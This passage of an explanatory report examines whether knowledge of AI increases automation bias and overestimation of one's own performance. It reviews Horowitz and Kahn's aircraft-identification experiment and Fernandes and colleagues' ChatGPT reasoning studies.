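# How knowledge of AI relates to automation bias and to overestimating one's own results

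## What is being measured: reliance on AI advice and judgment of one's own results

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid more than its accuracy warrants, above all by following its wrong advice. Researchers first described it in aviation and later found it in medicine, and it can affect anyone who decides with a machine's recommendation in view: a doctor writing a prescription, say, or an analyst judging whether an aircraft is hostile. A common remedy is to teach people about the machine. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommend qualification standards for what users must understand. Governments have taken a similar line. Nearly 60 countries had by October 2024 endorsed a declaration on military AI that calls for training to reduce automation bias,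 as Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) note in *What is Human in Judgment?*

Two findings raise doubts about that remedy. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) found, in an aircraft-identification experiment across nine countries, that people with a moderate background in AI changed their answers on an AI's advice more often than people with very little or extensive background. *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2025) found, in two experiments with ChatGPT, that the more highly people rated their technical understanding of AI, the more they overestimated their scores on a reasoning test.

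Horowitz and Kahn recorded whether people changed an answer, while Fernandes and colleagues compared the score people thought they had with their actual score. A person can follow every piece of bad advice and still estimate their score exactly, or use an aid well and still greatly overestimate their result. Whether the two errors tend to occur together is an open empirical question, and answering it requires measuring them separately.

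### Relying on an aid too much or too little

*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) gives a much-cited definition of the term as "the tendency to over-rely on automation". The difficulty is deciding how much reliance is too much. By Horowitz and Kahn's standard, people over-rely when they rely on an aid more than its reliability justifies. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, rejecting an algorithm's advice when following it would have been better.

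Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A person commits an error of commission by acting on wrong advice, and an error of omission by missing a problem that the aid did not flag. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes an older definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Both errors follow from this definition, because someone who relies on a cue instead of looking is misled when the cue is false and has nothing to go on when it is missing.

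Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita use Tesla's history as their example of omission errors and the US Army's Patriot missile system as their example of commission errors. In 2016, in the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, the software did not distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The driver had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. In 2003, failures in Patriot's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. The Army's practice was to default to the automated settings. Aversion to automation can also lead to deaths. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, when the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, its combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that output.

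Experiments can measure both omission and commission errors, though many do not. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants wrote prescriptions with software that could alert them to mistakes. Correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to give a needed alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people who had no software. Omissions outnumbered commissions overall, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of the three task conditions. The aircraft experiment could not measure omissions, because its participants either received a recommendation or, in the control condition, had no chance to revise their answer. Nobody could therefore overlook something because an aid had failed to alert them.

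### The four outcomes of advice

When a person can take or leave advice, four outcomes are possible. The names below follow Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, who applied them to military cadets and members of the public.

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |
| Advice is wrong | Automation bias | Correct rejection |

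Appropriate reliance means accepting AI advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong. This is demanding because the person has to tell good advice from bad in each case. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that someone who accepts everything from a highly accurate system will score well without judging the advice at all.

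Counting every case of following wrong advice as automation bias is in tension with defining the bias by the aid's reliability. Suppose an aid is right nine times in ten and the user cannot check it. Following it every time is then sensible, yet one decision in ten will land in the "automation bias" cell. A single entry in that cell shows that a person followed wrong advice, but not that doing so was unreasonable. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin dealt with this by counting only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft's features against a guide. They acknowledge a similar weakness in the aversion cell, since a person who keeps a first answer may distrust the algorithm or may simply feel sure of that answer.

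The table also omits the person's answer before they saw the advice. Raees and Papangelis distinguish eight combinations, based on whether the first answer, the advice and the final answer were each right or wrong. If someone answers wrongly, gets the same wrong answer from the AI and keeps it, traditional scoring counts this as over-reliance, even though the person may have ignored the AI. A newer scheme excludes such cases by counting only trials where the person and the AI initially disagree, because the final answer shows which judgment prevailed only in those trials.

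The main outcome in the aircraft experiment is a cruder measure, the switching rate, which is the share of trials in which a person changes a first answer after receiving advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. Suppose two analysts each see ten recommendations that contradict their first answers, five right and five wrong. If one switches on four of the right ones and none of the wrong ones, and the other does the reverse, both have a switching rate of 40%, though the first has used the aid almost perfectly and the second about as badly as possible. A group that switches more may therefore have more automation bias, less aversion to the advice, or both.

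### Knowing how well one has done

Metacognition is the monitoring of one's own thinking, and psychologists distinguish two abilities within it. One is metacognitive accuracy, which is how close people's estimates of their own results come to their actual results. Suppose Anna believes she answered 17 of 20 test questions correctly, but she got 13 right. Her overestimation is her estimate minus her score, 17 − 13 = 4 questions. (These figures are close to the averages in the first ChatGPT experiment.) If she had guessed 9, she would have been just as inaccurate, but she would have underestimated her score. If everyone in a group scored 13, and half guessed 17 while half guessed 9, the group would show no average overestimation even though each person was off by four questions.

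Metacognitive sensitivity is how well a person's confidence in each answer separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose Anna and Ben each answer 13 of 20 questions correctly, estimate that they got 17 right, and rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Anna's ratings average 93 on her right answers and 70 on her wrong ones, while Ben rates every answer 85. Both have an average confidence of about 85, which fits their estimate of 17, but only Anna's ratings help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* uses a simple index called discrimination, which is the average confidence on right answers minus the average confidence on wrong ones. It is 23 for Anna and 0 for Ben. Carla also scores 13, but she estimates 13 and rates every answer 65. Her metacognitive accuracy is perfect because her estimate matches her score,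 yet she has no metacognitive sensitivity. If they had ten minutes to check their work, Anna, though overconfident, could start with her lowest-rated answers, which are more likely to be wrong, while Carla's ratings would not help her choose which answers to check.

Researchers more often report sensitivity as an area under a curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong answer, counting ties as half. Ben's value is 0.5, which is chance level, and perfect separation gives 1. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, recommend this kind of measure over simple correlations because a general habit of giving high ratings does not distort it. They also caution that sensitivity depends on how well people do the task. Someone who is purely guessing on a two-choice task cannot tell their right answers from their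 wrong ones, because the right ones are luck. An AI that changes how many answers people get right can therefore change their measured sensitivity, even if their ability to judge their own answers stays the same.

Terms and sign conventions vary between papers, so readers should check both. Fleming and Lau list "metacognitive accuracy" as another name for sensitivity, while Fernandes and colleagues use the two terms for different things, as this report does. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment on assistants built on language models, subtracts the predicted score from the actual one, so a positive number means underestimation. Its participants underestimated themselves on average, with and without AI, so overestimation is not universal.

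In the pattern known as the Dunning-Kruger effect, people who do badly at a task overestimate their performance most, while the best performers tend to underestimate theirs slightly. The proposed explanation, which is disputed, is that doing a task well takes the same skill as recognising that one has done it badly, so people who lack that skill both do badly and struggle to recognise it. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, notes that low performers can be badly miscalibrated whether or not one accepts this explanation.

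Dunning and Kruger compared people by their skill at the task itself, such as logic or grammar. Both AI findings instead concern differences in what people know about AI, which is separate from skill at spotting aircraft or solving logic puzzles. Horowitz and Kahn use the term "Dunning-Kruger effect" for the idea that a little knowledge makes beginners overconfident, and they use this idea to predict reliance on a machine. This extends the original effect, so evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

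AI literacy means knowing what AI is, how it works and how to judge its output. Researchers measure it in different ways, by giving people a test or by asking them to rate themselves. The ChatGPT experiments used a self-rating, the Scale for the Assessment of Non-experts' AI Literacy (SNAIL), whose 31 items cover technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical application. Horowitz and Kahn combined a short quiz with questions about familiarity and experience into an AI background index that runs from 0 to 1.

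### Three curves and one short course

Suppose an army wants to give its soldiers or intelligence analysts a two-day course on AI that would raise their knowledge from low to middling. Whether the course is a good idea depends on how errors change as knowledge increases. The invented figures below show the share of wrong recommendations that people follow under each of three possible patterns.

| Shape | Low knowledge | Middling knowledge | High knowledge |
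|---|---|---|---|
| Falling straight line | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Inverted U | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Rise, then levelling off | 20% | 30% | 30% |

If the line falls, the course works, and a longer course works better. If the curve is an inverted U, the two-day course does harm that further study would undo, so the army should either teach the soldiers a great deal about AI or not teach them about it at all. If the curve rises and levels off, the course does the same harm and more teaching does not undo it, so the army should spend the money on something else, perhaps the design of the display or practice at catching the aid's mistakes.

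The last two rows differ only in the final column. To tell them apart, a researcher needs many participants who know a lot about AI, and few people in a sample of the general public do. The average in the nine-country experiment was 0.23 on the index. In their abstract, Horowitz and Kahn describe automation bias as "leveling off" at the highest levels of AI background, but in their results they describe a fall.

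A linear relationship between knowledge and bias can also be flat or rising. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review, reports that novices and experts alike had lapses in monitoring when several tasks competed for their attention, and that simple practice did not cure them. This seems to be a flat relationship, at least for experience. Among the radiologists Dratsch and colleagues tested, bias seems to fall with experience. When a supposed AI suggested the wrong category for a mammogram, the least experienced readers rated 19.8% correctly, the moderately experienced 24.8% and the most experienced 45.5%, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. But those readers differed in their experience of mammograms, so the result is weak evidence of how a lecture on neural networks would affect them. In the ChatGPT finding, overestimation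 rises with knowledge of AI. If that relationship were causal, each added hour of technical instruction would make self-assessment a little worse.

That condition applies to all these curves when they come from surveys. People with middling knowledge of AI differ from people with little in age, schooling and much else, so a course might not produce the same difference in a given soldier. If the vertical axis measures switching, as it does in the aircraft experiment, part of the rise may come from beginners learning to accept good advice, which an instructor would count as success.

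## The case that a little AI knowledge is worse than none

Horowitz and Kahn predicted that reliance on AI would rise and then fall as people's background in it grew, and they preregistered the experiment that tested this. They argued that people with no background in AI distrust it and keep to their own answers. People with a little background, in their view, have read about AI, used it and perhaps written some code, so they think they understand it and take its advice. They expected people with a lot of background to know when a system's output needs checking, and so to accept its advice in some cases and question it in others.

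On this account, a short introductory course would remove a crude but useful suspicion before people had learned anything that could replace it.

Overconfidence alone would not produce this curve, because a first lesson can also leave a beginner wrongly convinced that AI is useless. Reliance rises only if a little knowledge makes people think better of AI as well as overestimate their understanding of it. Horowitz and Kahn found that people with more AI background trusted AI more, and they suggest that trust may link background to reliance. The falling half of the curve also requires experts to be more discerning about when to rely on AI, not merely more stubborn.

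### The beginner's bubble

The idea that beginners start out cautious and then become overconfident comes from the psychologists Carmen Sanchez and David Dunning. *Overconfidence among beginners* (Sanchez and Dunning, 2018) reported six studies, four of which had people learn an unfamiliar task. In one version, they diagnosed "zombie diseases" from physical symptoms. Psychologists call this multicue probabilistic learning, in which each of several clues makes one answer more likely but not certain.

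Dunning explains the set-up in a co-written op-ed, which appears in Hot Air's *Skeptics say "do your own research." It's not that simple* (2022). The diseases were fictitious, so nobody had experience with them. Participants judged whether each hypothetical patient was healthy or sick, and learned after each case whether they were right. Because the symptoms were an imperfect guide, even a good diagnostician should have remained somewhat unsure.

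At the start, participants were right 55% of the time and thought they were right 50% of the time, so if anything they slightly underrated themselves. The writer Annie Duke gives these figures in *Bad News in the Event of a Zombie Apocalypse*, citing an article by the psychologists Sanchez and Dunning in *Harvard Business Review*. After only a few cases, participants' confidence rose well above their accuracy. Sanchez and Dunning call this the "beginner's bubble" and trace it to theories that people formed too early and too eagerly. Suppose the first two patients with a rash both turn out to be sick. A learner who concludes that a rash means disease will feel sure about the next patient with a rash, though the rash may be only a weak clue.

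Later cases contradicted some of these theories, and people revised them. Meanwhile, their confidence levelled off while their accuracy kept improving gradually, so the gap between the two narrowed. Then confidence began to climb again.

The remaining two studies tested for the same pattern outside the laboratory, using surveys of financial literacy. People's ratings of their own financial knowledge rose steeply with age among young adults, levelled off, and then rose again in late adulthood. Actual knowledge rose slowly and steadily with age. Because the surveys compared people of different ages, they show the pattern across a population, not how any one person's confidence changes over a lifetime.

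The claim that a little knowledge is worse than none differs from the Dunning-Kruger effect. In the first of the 1999 studies behind that effect, a test of judging humour, the bottom quarter of scorers overestimated themselves most, according to the British Psychological Society's *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect*. Applied directly to AI, that result would suggest that the people who know least are the most overconfident, and that overconfidence falls as knowledge grows. In the 2018 experiments, however, people were cautious at first and only then became overconfident.

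The two results are compatible if being bad at something differs from being new to it. People who score in the bottom quarter on a humour test have heard jokes all their lives and have had plenty of time to form theories about what is funny, whereas everyone started with no experience of the zombie disease. The 1999 test had few or no complete beginners, so it could not have shown how they behave.

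Popular accounts have blurred the difference. The British Psychological Society article notes that online explanations of the Dunning-Kruger effect often include a graph of confidence against competence that is not based on real data. Horowitz and Kahn also refer to "a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect", but they cite the 2018 paper when they compare their results with it, and their prediction that people with no background will be cautious fits only the 2018 account.

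The zombie experiments better support the predicted rise in reliance on AI advice with a little knowledge than the predicted fall with more. Participants' confidence never fell in those experiments; it levelled off while accuracy caught up somewhat, then rose again. The results don't imply that people with a lot of experience will feel less sure than people with a little, so the fall in reliance must have another cause, presumably what experts know about the failures of AI.

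The two studies also involve confidence in different things. The would-be doctors were overconfident in their own diagnoses, which should make a person less willing to accept a second opinion. For reliance on an AI to rise, people must be overconfident about the AI or their grasp of it. Sanchez and Dunning did not test this, but it is a plausible extension, since a person who has used a translation app and a music recommender may well have formed exuberant theories about what algorithms can do.

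### Overconfidence in the middle of the science scale

Surveys of scientific knowledge also provide evidence that overconfidence can peak above the lowest level of knowledge. In *Intermediate levels of scientific knowledge are associated with overconfidence*, Lackner and colleagues (2023) analysed four large surveys spanning 30 years in Europe and the United States. They measured confidence by whether people who lacked the right answer said "don't know" or gave a wrong answer, which avoided asking them to rate their own ability or compare themselves with others.

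Suppose two people each get five of ten questions right, but the first answers the other five wrongly and the second says "don't know" to them. They have the same knowledge score, but the first was far more confident than that score justified. With this measure, overconfidence was greatest among people with intermediate knowledge. A 2024 commentary in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, *Intermediate science knowledge predicts overconfidence*, lists "beginner's bubble" among its keywords, so others have also made the connection with the zombie experiments.

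The pattern is useful to Horowitz and Kahn because it is based on large samples of ordinary people and on actual knowledge, measured by questions with right answers. But the measure has a weakness. If the questions are true-or-false, someone who knows nothing but always guesses will get about half right, which puts them in the middle of the knowledge scale with many wrong answers. Someone equally ignorant who always says "don't know" will score zero and look modest. Willingness to guess can therefore put people in the middle of the scale and make them look overconfident, even if they have learned nothing. This could explain some of the observed peak, but how much is a separate question.

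LIP (2023), the Portuguese physics laboratory that hosted part of the project, also cautioned in its press release that the measure might not apply to subjects outside science or to surveys that penalise wrong answers heavily. It added that the study does not establish causes and that the pattern varied between individuals and cultures.

In the science surveys, the overconfident people in the middle also had the least positive attitudes to science. This fits poorly with Horowitz and Kahn's theory, which requires people with a little knowledge of AI to view it favourably and follow it. The difference may be that people use AI as a product but mostly encounter science as a set of authorities, so a little knowledge could make them enthusiastic about AI and resentful of science. In that case, the science surveys would be parallel evidence for overconfidence but not for reliance.

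### The aircraft experiment

The direct evidence comes from a survey experiment that Horowitz and Kahn ran in 2022 with just over 9,000 adults. Their samples represented the adult populations of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan and South Korea, and the urban populations of China and Russia. They chose countries that differed in AI industry, region and political system. Eight of the nine were in the top 20 of a Stanford University ranking of national strength in AI. Russia ranked lower, but its government had announced that it aimed to lead the field.

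Respondents had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, based on the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail. They first did five practice rounds with clear images, no time limit and immediate feedback. The task was evidently hard, because the average respondent got 2.65 of the five right, compared with the 2.5 expected from random guessing.

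Ten test rounds followed, five easier and then five harder. Respondents now had only ten or seven seconds, and part of the aircraft was obscured. Kahn and colleagues explain that the harder images completely hid one of the three features, so respondents could not confirm the right answer by looking.

After respondents gave a first answer, they received a recommendation from a "team member", either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The team member was described either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" in identifying aircraft under these conditions or as still being tested and trained. The wording was the same for the algorithm and the analyst, apart from the words naming them. The experiment randomized the source, the description and whether the recommendation was right. Respondents then saw a reminder of their first answer and could keep it or change it.

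There were eight kinds of advice, plus a control condition in which respondents learned that their team could not reach them. After the ten rounds, respondents answered the questions used to calculate the background index and others about their attitudes to AI.

Horowitz and Kahn randomly assigned the descriptions of the AI, so if people switch more for an AI described as well tested than for one described as still in testing, the description caused the difference. People's backgrounds were not randomly assigned, so differences between people with different backgrounds could have other causes, even though Horowitz and Kahn adjusted for age, gender, education, political ideology, attitudes to AI, practice score and country.

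Half of the eight kinds of advice were right and half were wrong, so the AI was in effect no more accurate than a coin toss, however impressive its description. Respondents had no way of knowing this. The even split also meant that the advice contradicted about half of all first answers, regardless of how good those answers were. People had little reason to switch when the advice agreed with them, so a switching rate of 25% implies that they switched in roughly half of the disagreements.

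### The rise and the fall

Overall, people changed their answer in 23% of the trials in which they received advice. To see how this varied with AI background, Horowitz and Kahn used the trials with AI advice to estimate the probability of switching at each level of the index, holding the other characteristics at their averages. They did the same for each of the index's components. The table gives the predicted rates from their June 2023 preprint. The abstract of the version that *International Studies Quarterly* published in March 2024 makes the same claims about the curve.

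| Measure of AI background | Switching at the lowest level | Switching at the peak | Switching at the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background index | 20% | 25% | 16% |
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |

The result's main strength is that all four rows rise and then fall. Having heard about AI from friends or the news, answering quiz questions about it and having used or programmed it are different things, so a quirk of one questionnaire would not explain why the others show the same curve. Familiarity shows the biggest rise, ten percentage points, and differs from the other measures in that its most familiar respondents still switch more than its least familiar. Taken alone, that row would suggest that a little familiarity is worse than none and that a lot is slightly worse than none too.

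The predictions come from a logistic regression, a standard model for outcomes that either happen or do not. It works with the log-odds of switching, meaning the logarithm of the chance that a person switches divided by the chance that they do not. With B for the background index, the relevant part of the fitted equation is

log-odds of switching = baseline + 1.289 × B − 1.547 × B²

The squared term lets the curve bend. When B is small, B² is tiny and the first term dominates, so switching rises. As B grows, the second term grows faster than the first and pulls switching down. At B = 0.4, the two terms add about 0.27 to the log-odds, which raises a person's chance of switching from 20% to 25%. At B = 1, they subtract about 0.26, which lowers it from 20% to 16%. Both coefficients are statistically significant. But nobody in the sample had a background score above about 0.9, where the equation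 gives roughly 19%, so the 16% is an extrapolation.

The unadjusted averages also rise and then fall, but they peak earlier, near the average score of about 0.22. By about 0.31, the 75th percentile, the rate has started to decline and level out. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the differences between these averages and the regression results to the regression's controls and other adjustments.

Because the peak comes so early, the people who switched most in the unadjusted data were close to the typical member of the public, who had heard of AI, perhaps used it and could answer little of the quiz. "A little knowledge" here therefore means ordinary familiarity with AI rather than a specialist's partial training. If the theory holds, ordinary adults are the group most prone to lean on AI, and the cautious people who know the least about it are unusual.

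The equation is also based on fewer people than the full sample. Respondents received AI advice in 39,903 trials, but the regression uses only 26,214 of them, about two thirds, probably because it includes political ideology and attitudes to AI, and many people had no score on one or the other. The attitude questions offered a "don't know" option, which people who know nothing about AI would probably choose more often than others. If so, the regression leaves out some of the people whose caution the theory is about.

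The difference of five percentage points between people with no AI background and those with a middling one is modest, but it is not small compared with the other influences in the experiment. Moving from an easier to a harder round raised switching under AI advice by about 3.5 points, and describing the AI as thoroughly tested raised it by about 1.7. Someone planning a display for a military system would probably consider the wording about testing important, and on these figures the difference by AI background is about three times as large.

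The most direct support for the claim that experts are more discriminating, as the theory requires, is in the appendix to Horowitz and Kahn's paper. They looked at cases where people switched from a wrong answer to follow correct advice, or from a correct answer to follow wrong advice. Among people who had scored below 60% during practice, the share of these switches that corrected a mistake rose with AI background, from around 50% to nearly 70%. However, Horowitz and Kahn draw their conclusion chiefly for people who had done badly during practice.

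### Trust in AI and the label on the system

Respondents' opinions of AI were mixed but mostly favorable. About 73% agreed that it has many beneficial applications and 62% found it exciting, while 43% thought it dangerous and 36% thought it sinister. About 46% agreed that AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans. Horowitz and Kahn combined seven such statements into a trust score.

People with the least trust were the most inclined to reject the AI's advice, and they paid little attention to how well tested it was. People with above-average trust were substantially more likely to switch when the AI was described as having completed its testing. Horowitz and Kahn think people must first be willing to listen to an AI at all, and only then consider how good the particular system is. This interpretation is reasonable and fits their theory, since it explains why someone with no background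 might dismiss good and poor systems alike.

The regressions are harder to reconcile with the theory. In all four models behind the table above, the coefficient on attitudes to AI is negative, though it is clearly distinguishable from zero only in the model for familiarity. If higher scores mean friendlier attitudes, people who liked AI more switched slightly less once the model accounted for their background and other characteristics. The plotted relation between trust and switching is curved, so a straight-line coefficient may summarize it poorly. Still, the theory holds that background affects trust and trust affects reliance, and the evidence for the second step is less consistent than the paper's conclusion suggests.

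The label had different effects for human and AI advisers. When the adviser was described as extensively tested, respondents switched their answers most often if the advice came from the human analyst. When testing was still under way, they switched more often for the AI. Respondents therefore had no general preference for machine advice, though Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may prefer even an unfinished algorithm to a human analyst who is still learning.

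### Why the public, and what that leaves open

Horowitz and Kahn give several reasons for studying a military decision by surveying ordinary adults in nine countries. Earlier work on automation bias had often focused on pilots, used small samples or looked at automation without AI. Survey experiments on the public have been productive in other parts of international relations, such as research on why democracies seldom fight one another. Large cross-national surveys had found that attitudes to AI differ between cultures, and a sample from one profession in one country would miss those differences. They also cite research in which experts and the public made decisions of similar quality, so studying the public can teach us something about elites without the influence of experts' prior training.

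The last reason is also partly an argument against using a public sample. If prior training would distort the results, then experts and the public are not interchangeable in this task, and the public's behaviour is a poor guide to what trained officers will do. The theory also implies that background changes how people use advice. There is still a good case for the public sample, because a test of the curve needs people with no AI background, and a military headquarters may have few of them. Kahn and colleagues have since found that West Point cadets switch less than comparable members of the public.

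Horowitz and Kahn acknowledge that background, trust and confidence are entangled and that they could only partly separate them. They suggest that later work compare a military scenario with a civilian one, study people who work in national security, and try other military tasks. The choice of task may be the most serious limitation. Spotting the shape of a wingtip in seven seconds gives a person who understands AI very little chance to use that knowledge. They cannot question the system, look at its record or test it on an easy case, which is how they would ordinarily decide when to check it.

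The survey's age also matters, because it dates from 2022 and far more people have used AI since. Kahn and colleagues argue that this changes little. Even if knowledge has grown, they say, the average person is still in the early stages of learning about AI, and they would expect a public sample to behave the same way today. But in the unadjusted 2022 data, the average person was already near the peak of the curve. If the curve describes what happens as people learn, and the public has learned much since then, the typical adult should now be past the peak and switching less than before. Repeating the survey with a new sample from the same nine countries could test this.

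## The case that people who know more about AI overestimate their results more

In both ChatGPT experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, people who rated their technical understanding of AI higher tended to overestimate their scores slightly more. People who understand how language models work presumably know that the models make mistakes, so one might have expected them to allow for this when judging their own results.

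The figures below come from the January 2025 preprint. *Computers in Human Behavior* published the paper as *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, online in October 2025 and in its February 2026 volume.

### Scores and estimates in the two experiments

Participants answered 20 logical reasoning questions from the American Law School Admission Test. Those in the AI groups used ChatGPT with GPT-4o and had to prompt it at least once before deciding on an answer. The second experiment added a group that worked without AI.

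| Group | People | Average score | Average estimate | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, with ChatGPT | 246 | 12.98 | 16.50 | 3.5 |
| Experiment 2, with ChatGPT | 245 | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.8 |
| Experiment 2, without AI | 207 | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.9 |

In the first experiment, nobody scored more than 16, so the average person claimed a better result than anyone achieved.

In their second experiment, Fernandes and colleagues tested whether people overestimated their scores because they hadn't bothered to think about their estimates. They told participants they would earn a 50 pence bonus if their estimate closely matched their score, though everyone received it in the end. The overestimation didn't shrink, but 50 pence is a weak incentive in a session that took the ChatGPT users about 52 minutes.

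People without AI overestimated their results by about as much as people with it. ChatGPT users scored 3.6 questions higher than people working alone and estimated their scores 3.5 questions higher, so on average they seem to have allowed for the chatbot's help about correctly and been as overconfident as people are without it. ChatGPT also didn't make their confidence in individual answers less informative. The chance that a right answer had received more confidence than a wrong one was 62% with AI and 61% without.

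The two groups are not perfectly comparable, because Fernandes and colleagues excluded 43 people from the group without AI and only five from the ChatGPT group, mostly for finishing too quickly. Still, these results give little reason to think ChatGPT caused the overestimation. The claim about AI literacy is separate, because it concerns which ChatGPT users overestimated more.

### How much technical understanding matters

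Of the three parts of the SNAIL questionnaire, only self-rated technical understanding had a statistically significant correlation with overestimation in both experiments. The correlation was 0.21 in the first experiment and 0.20 in the second, which is small on a scale where 0 means no straight-line relation and 1 means a perfect one. The correlations were 0.10 and 0.14 for critical appraisal, and 0.05 and 0.09 for practical application.

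In the first experiment, technical understanding and overestimation had a correlation of 0.21. The standard deviation of overestimation, a measure of how widely people are spread around the average, was about 3.9 questions, so one standard deviation more technical understanding went with about 0.8 of a question more overestimation (0.21 × 3.9). The average participant overestimated by 3.5 questions. The fitted line therefore puts someone one standard deviation below average in technical understanding at about 2.7 questions and someone one standard deviation above at about 4.3, both large overestimates. Technical understanding accounts for about 4% of the differences between people in how much they overestimated.

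Overestimation can rise because people guess higher or because they do worse. The two parts can be separated, because a correlation multiplied by a standard deviation gives the change in questions:

change in overestimation = (correlation with estimate × spread of estimates) − (correlation with score × spread of scores)

For technical understanding in the first experiment, this gives

(0.17 × 3.71) − (−0.06 × 2.88) = 0.63 + 0.17 = 0.80

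Higher estimates accounted for nearly 80% of the extra overestimation, and for about 85% in the second experiment. The same calculation for all three parts of the questionnaire gives the following changes, in number of questions, for each additional standard deviation of self-rated literacy.

| Part of SNAIL | Experiment | Estimate | Score | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical understanding | 1 | +0.6 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
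| Technical understanding | 2 | +0.6 | −0.1 | +0.7 |
| Critical appraisal | 1 | +0.5 | +0.2 | +0.3 |
| Critical appraisal | 2 | +0.7 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| Practical application | 1 | +0.4 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Practical application | 2 | +0.6 | +0.3 | +0.3 |

People who rated themselves highly on any part of the questionnaire tended to give higher estimates of their own scores. In the second experiment, the increase was nearly the same for all three parts. Those who rated themselves good at judging AI output or using AI scored slightly higher, which justified part of their confidence, but those who rated their technical understanding highly did not. None of these differences in score is statistically distinguishable from zero, so this explanation of why the three parts differ in how they relate to overestimation is tentative.

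The best argument for taking the link seriously is that a second sample of nearly the same size gave almost the same figure, despite the bonus. Without that second result, the link could easily be luck, since Fernandes and colleagues call it "unexpected" and found it among dozens of correlations. Luck in the test can't easily explain it either, because the questionnaire is a separate measure from both the score and the estimate. In the second experiment, people with more self-rated technical understanding were also worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, with a correlation of −0.21. The corresponding figure in the first experiment was −0.10, which could be chance.

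The size of the link is uncertain. With about 245 people, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.21 runs from about 0.09 to 0.33. At the low end, people whose technical understanding was one standard deviation higher would overestimate their results by only a third of a question more, on average.

The reason for the link is also unclear. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that familiarity with AI may strengthen people's general tendency to consider themselves better than average. Alternatively, some people may rate themselves generously on everything, including their knowledge of AI and their performance on logic tests. The second experiment could have helped decide between these explanations, but Fernandes and colleagues gave the literacy questionnaire only to the people who used ChatGPT, so the results can't show whether self-rated AI experts also overestimate their scores when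 they work alone. If they do, the link has little to do with using AI.

Fernandes and colleagues reported only linear correlations for literacy. A correlation of 0.2 could mean that overestimation rises steadily with technical understanding, that it rises and then levels off, or that it follows an inverted U with most participants on the rising side. The results therefore neither show nor rule out the kind of curve that Horowitz and Kahn reported for switching. Fernandes and colleagues have put the data from both experiments online, so other researchers can test for a curve by adding a squared term, as Horowitz and Kahn did, though fewer than 500 ChatGPT users may be too few to detect a slight one.

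### Stronger claims in the press

The preprint says that higher AI literacy "was linked to" less accurate self-assessment and warns that the correlations are small. Aalto University's press release, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, quotes Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, as saying that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". "Brings" implies that literacy causes the overconfidence, but Fernandes and colleagues did not teach anyone about AI or assign people to different levels of knowledge.

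The people who did best on the logic questions overestimated their results least, so the result is not a reversal of the Dunning-Kruger effect, although the press release also describes it as one. That effect concerns skill at the task, and technical understanding of AI had almost no relation to how well people did on the questions.

Some news reports went further. Live Science's *The more that people use AI* links overestimation to how much people use AI in its headline, and says that the most experienced users trusted the quality of the chatbot's answers most. But practical application, the part of the questionnaire closest to experience of using AI, had correlations with overestimation that were too small to distinguish from zero. Futurism's *Mind Games* calls the "AI literate" participants the worst offenders, which suggests a distinct group whose errors stood out. However, the study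 measured literacy on a continuous scale, and people at every level overestimated their results.

Dolan (2025) describes the research more carefully in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, using "provides evidence" and "suggests". But he still describes AI as distorting people's ability to assess their performance, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that people who had no AI also overestimated theirs.

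### Whether the Dunning-Kruger pattern vanished

Fernandes and colleagues also claim that the usual Dunning-Kruger pattern disappeared when people used ChatGPT. At first sight, their averages show the opposite. In the first experiment, the 110 lowest scorers averaged 10.8 correct answers and estimated 15.3, which is 4.5 too many. The 22 highest scorers all got 16 and estimated 17.7 on average, 1.7 too many.

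They argue that a general habit of overestimating could produce such a difference by itself, partly because people near the maximum of 20 have little room to overestimate. To separate this habit from a real difference in self-knowledge, they fitted a Bayesian model, a type of statistical model that gives a range of plausible values for each unknown quantity. It assigns each person an underlying skill and describes scores and estimates as

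expected share of questions right = Φ(skill)

expected share a person claims = Φ((skill + *b*) / *σ*)

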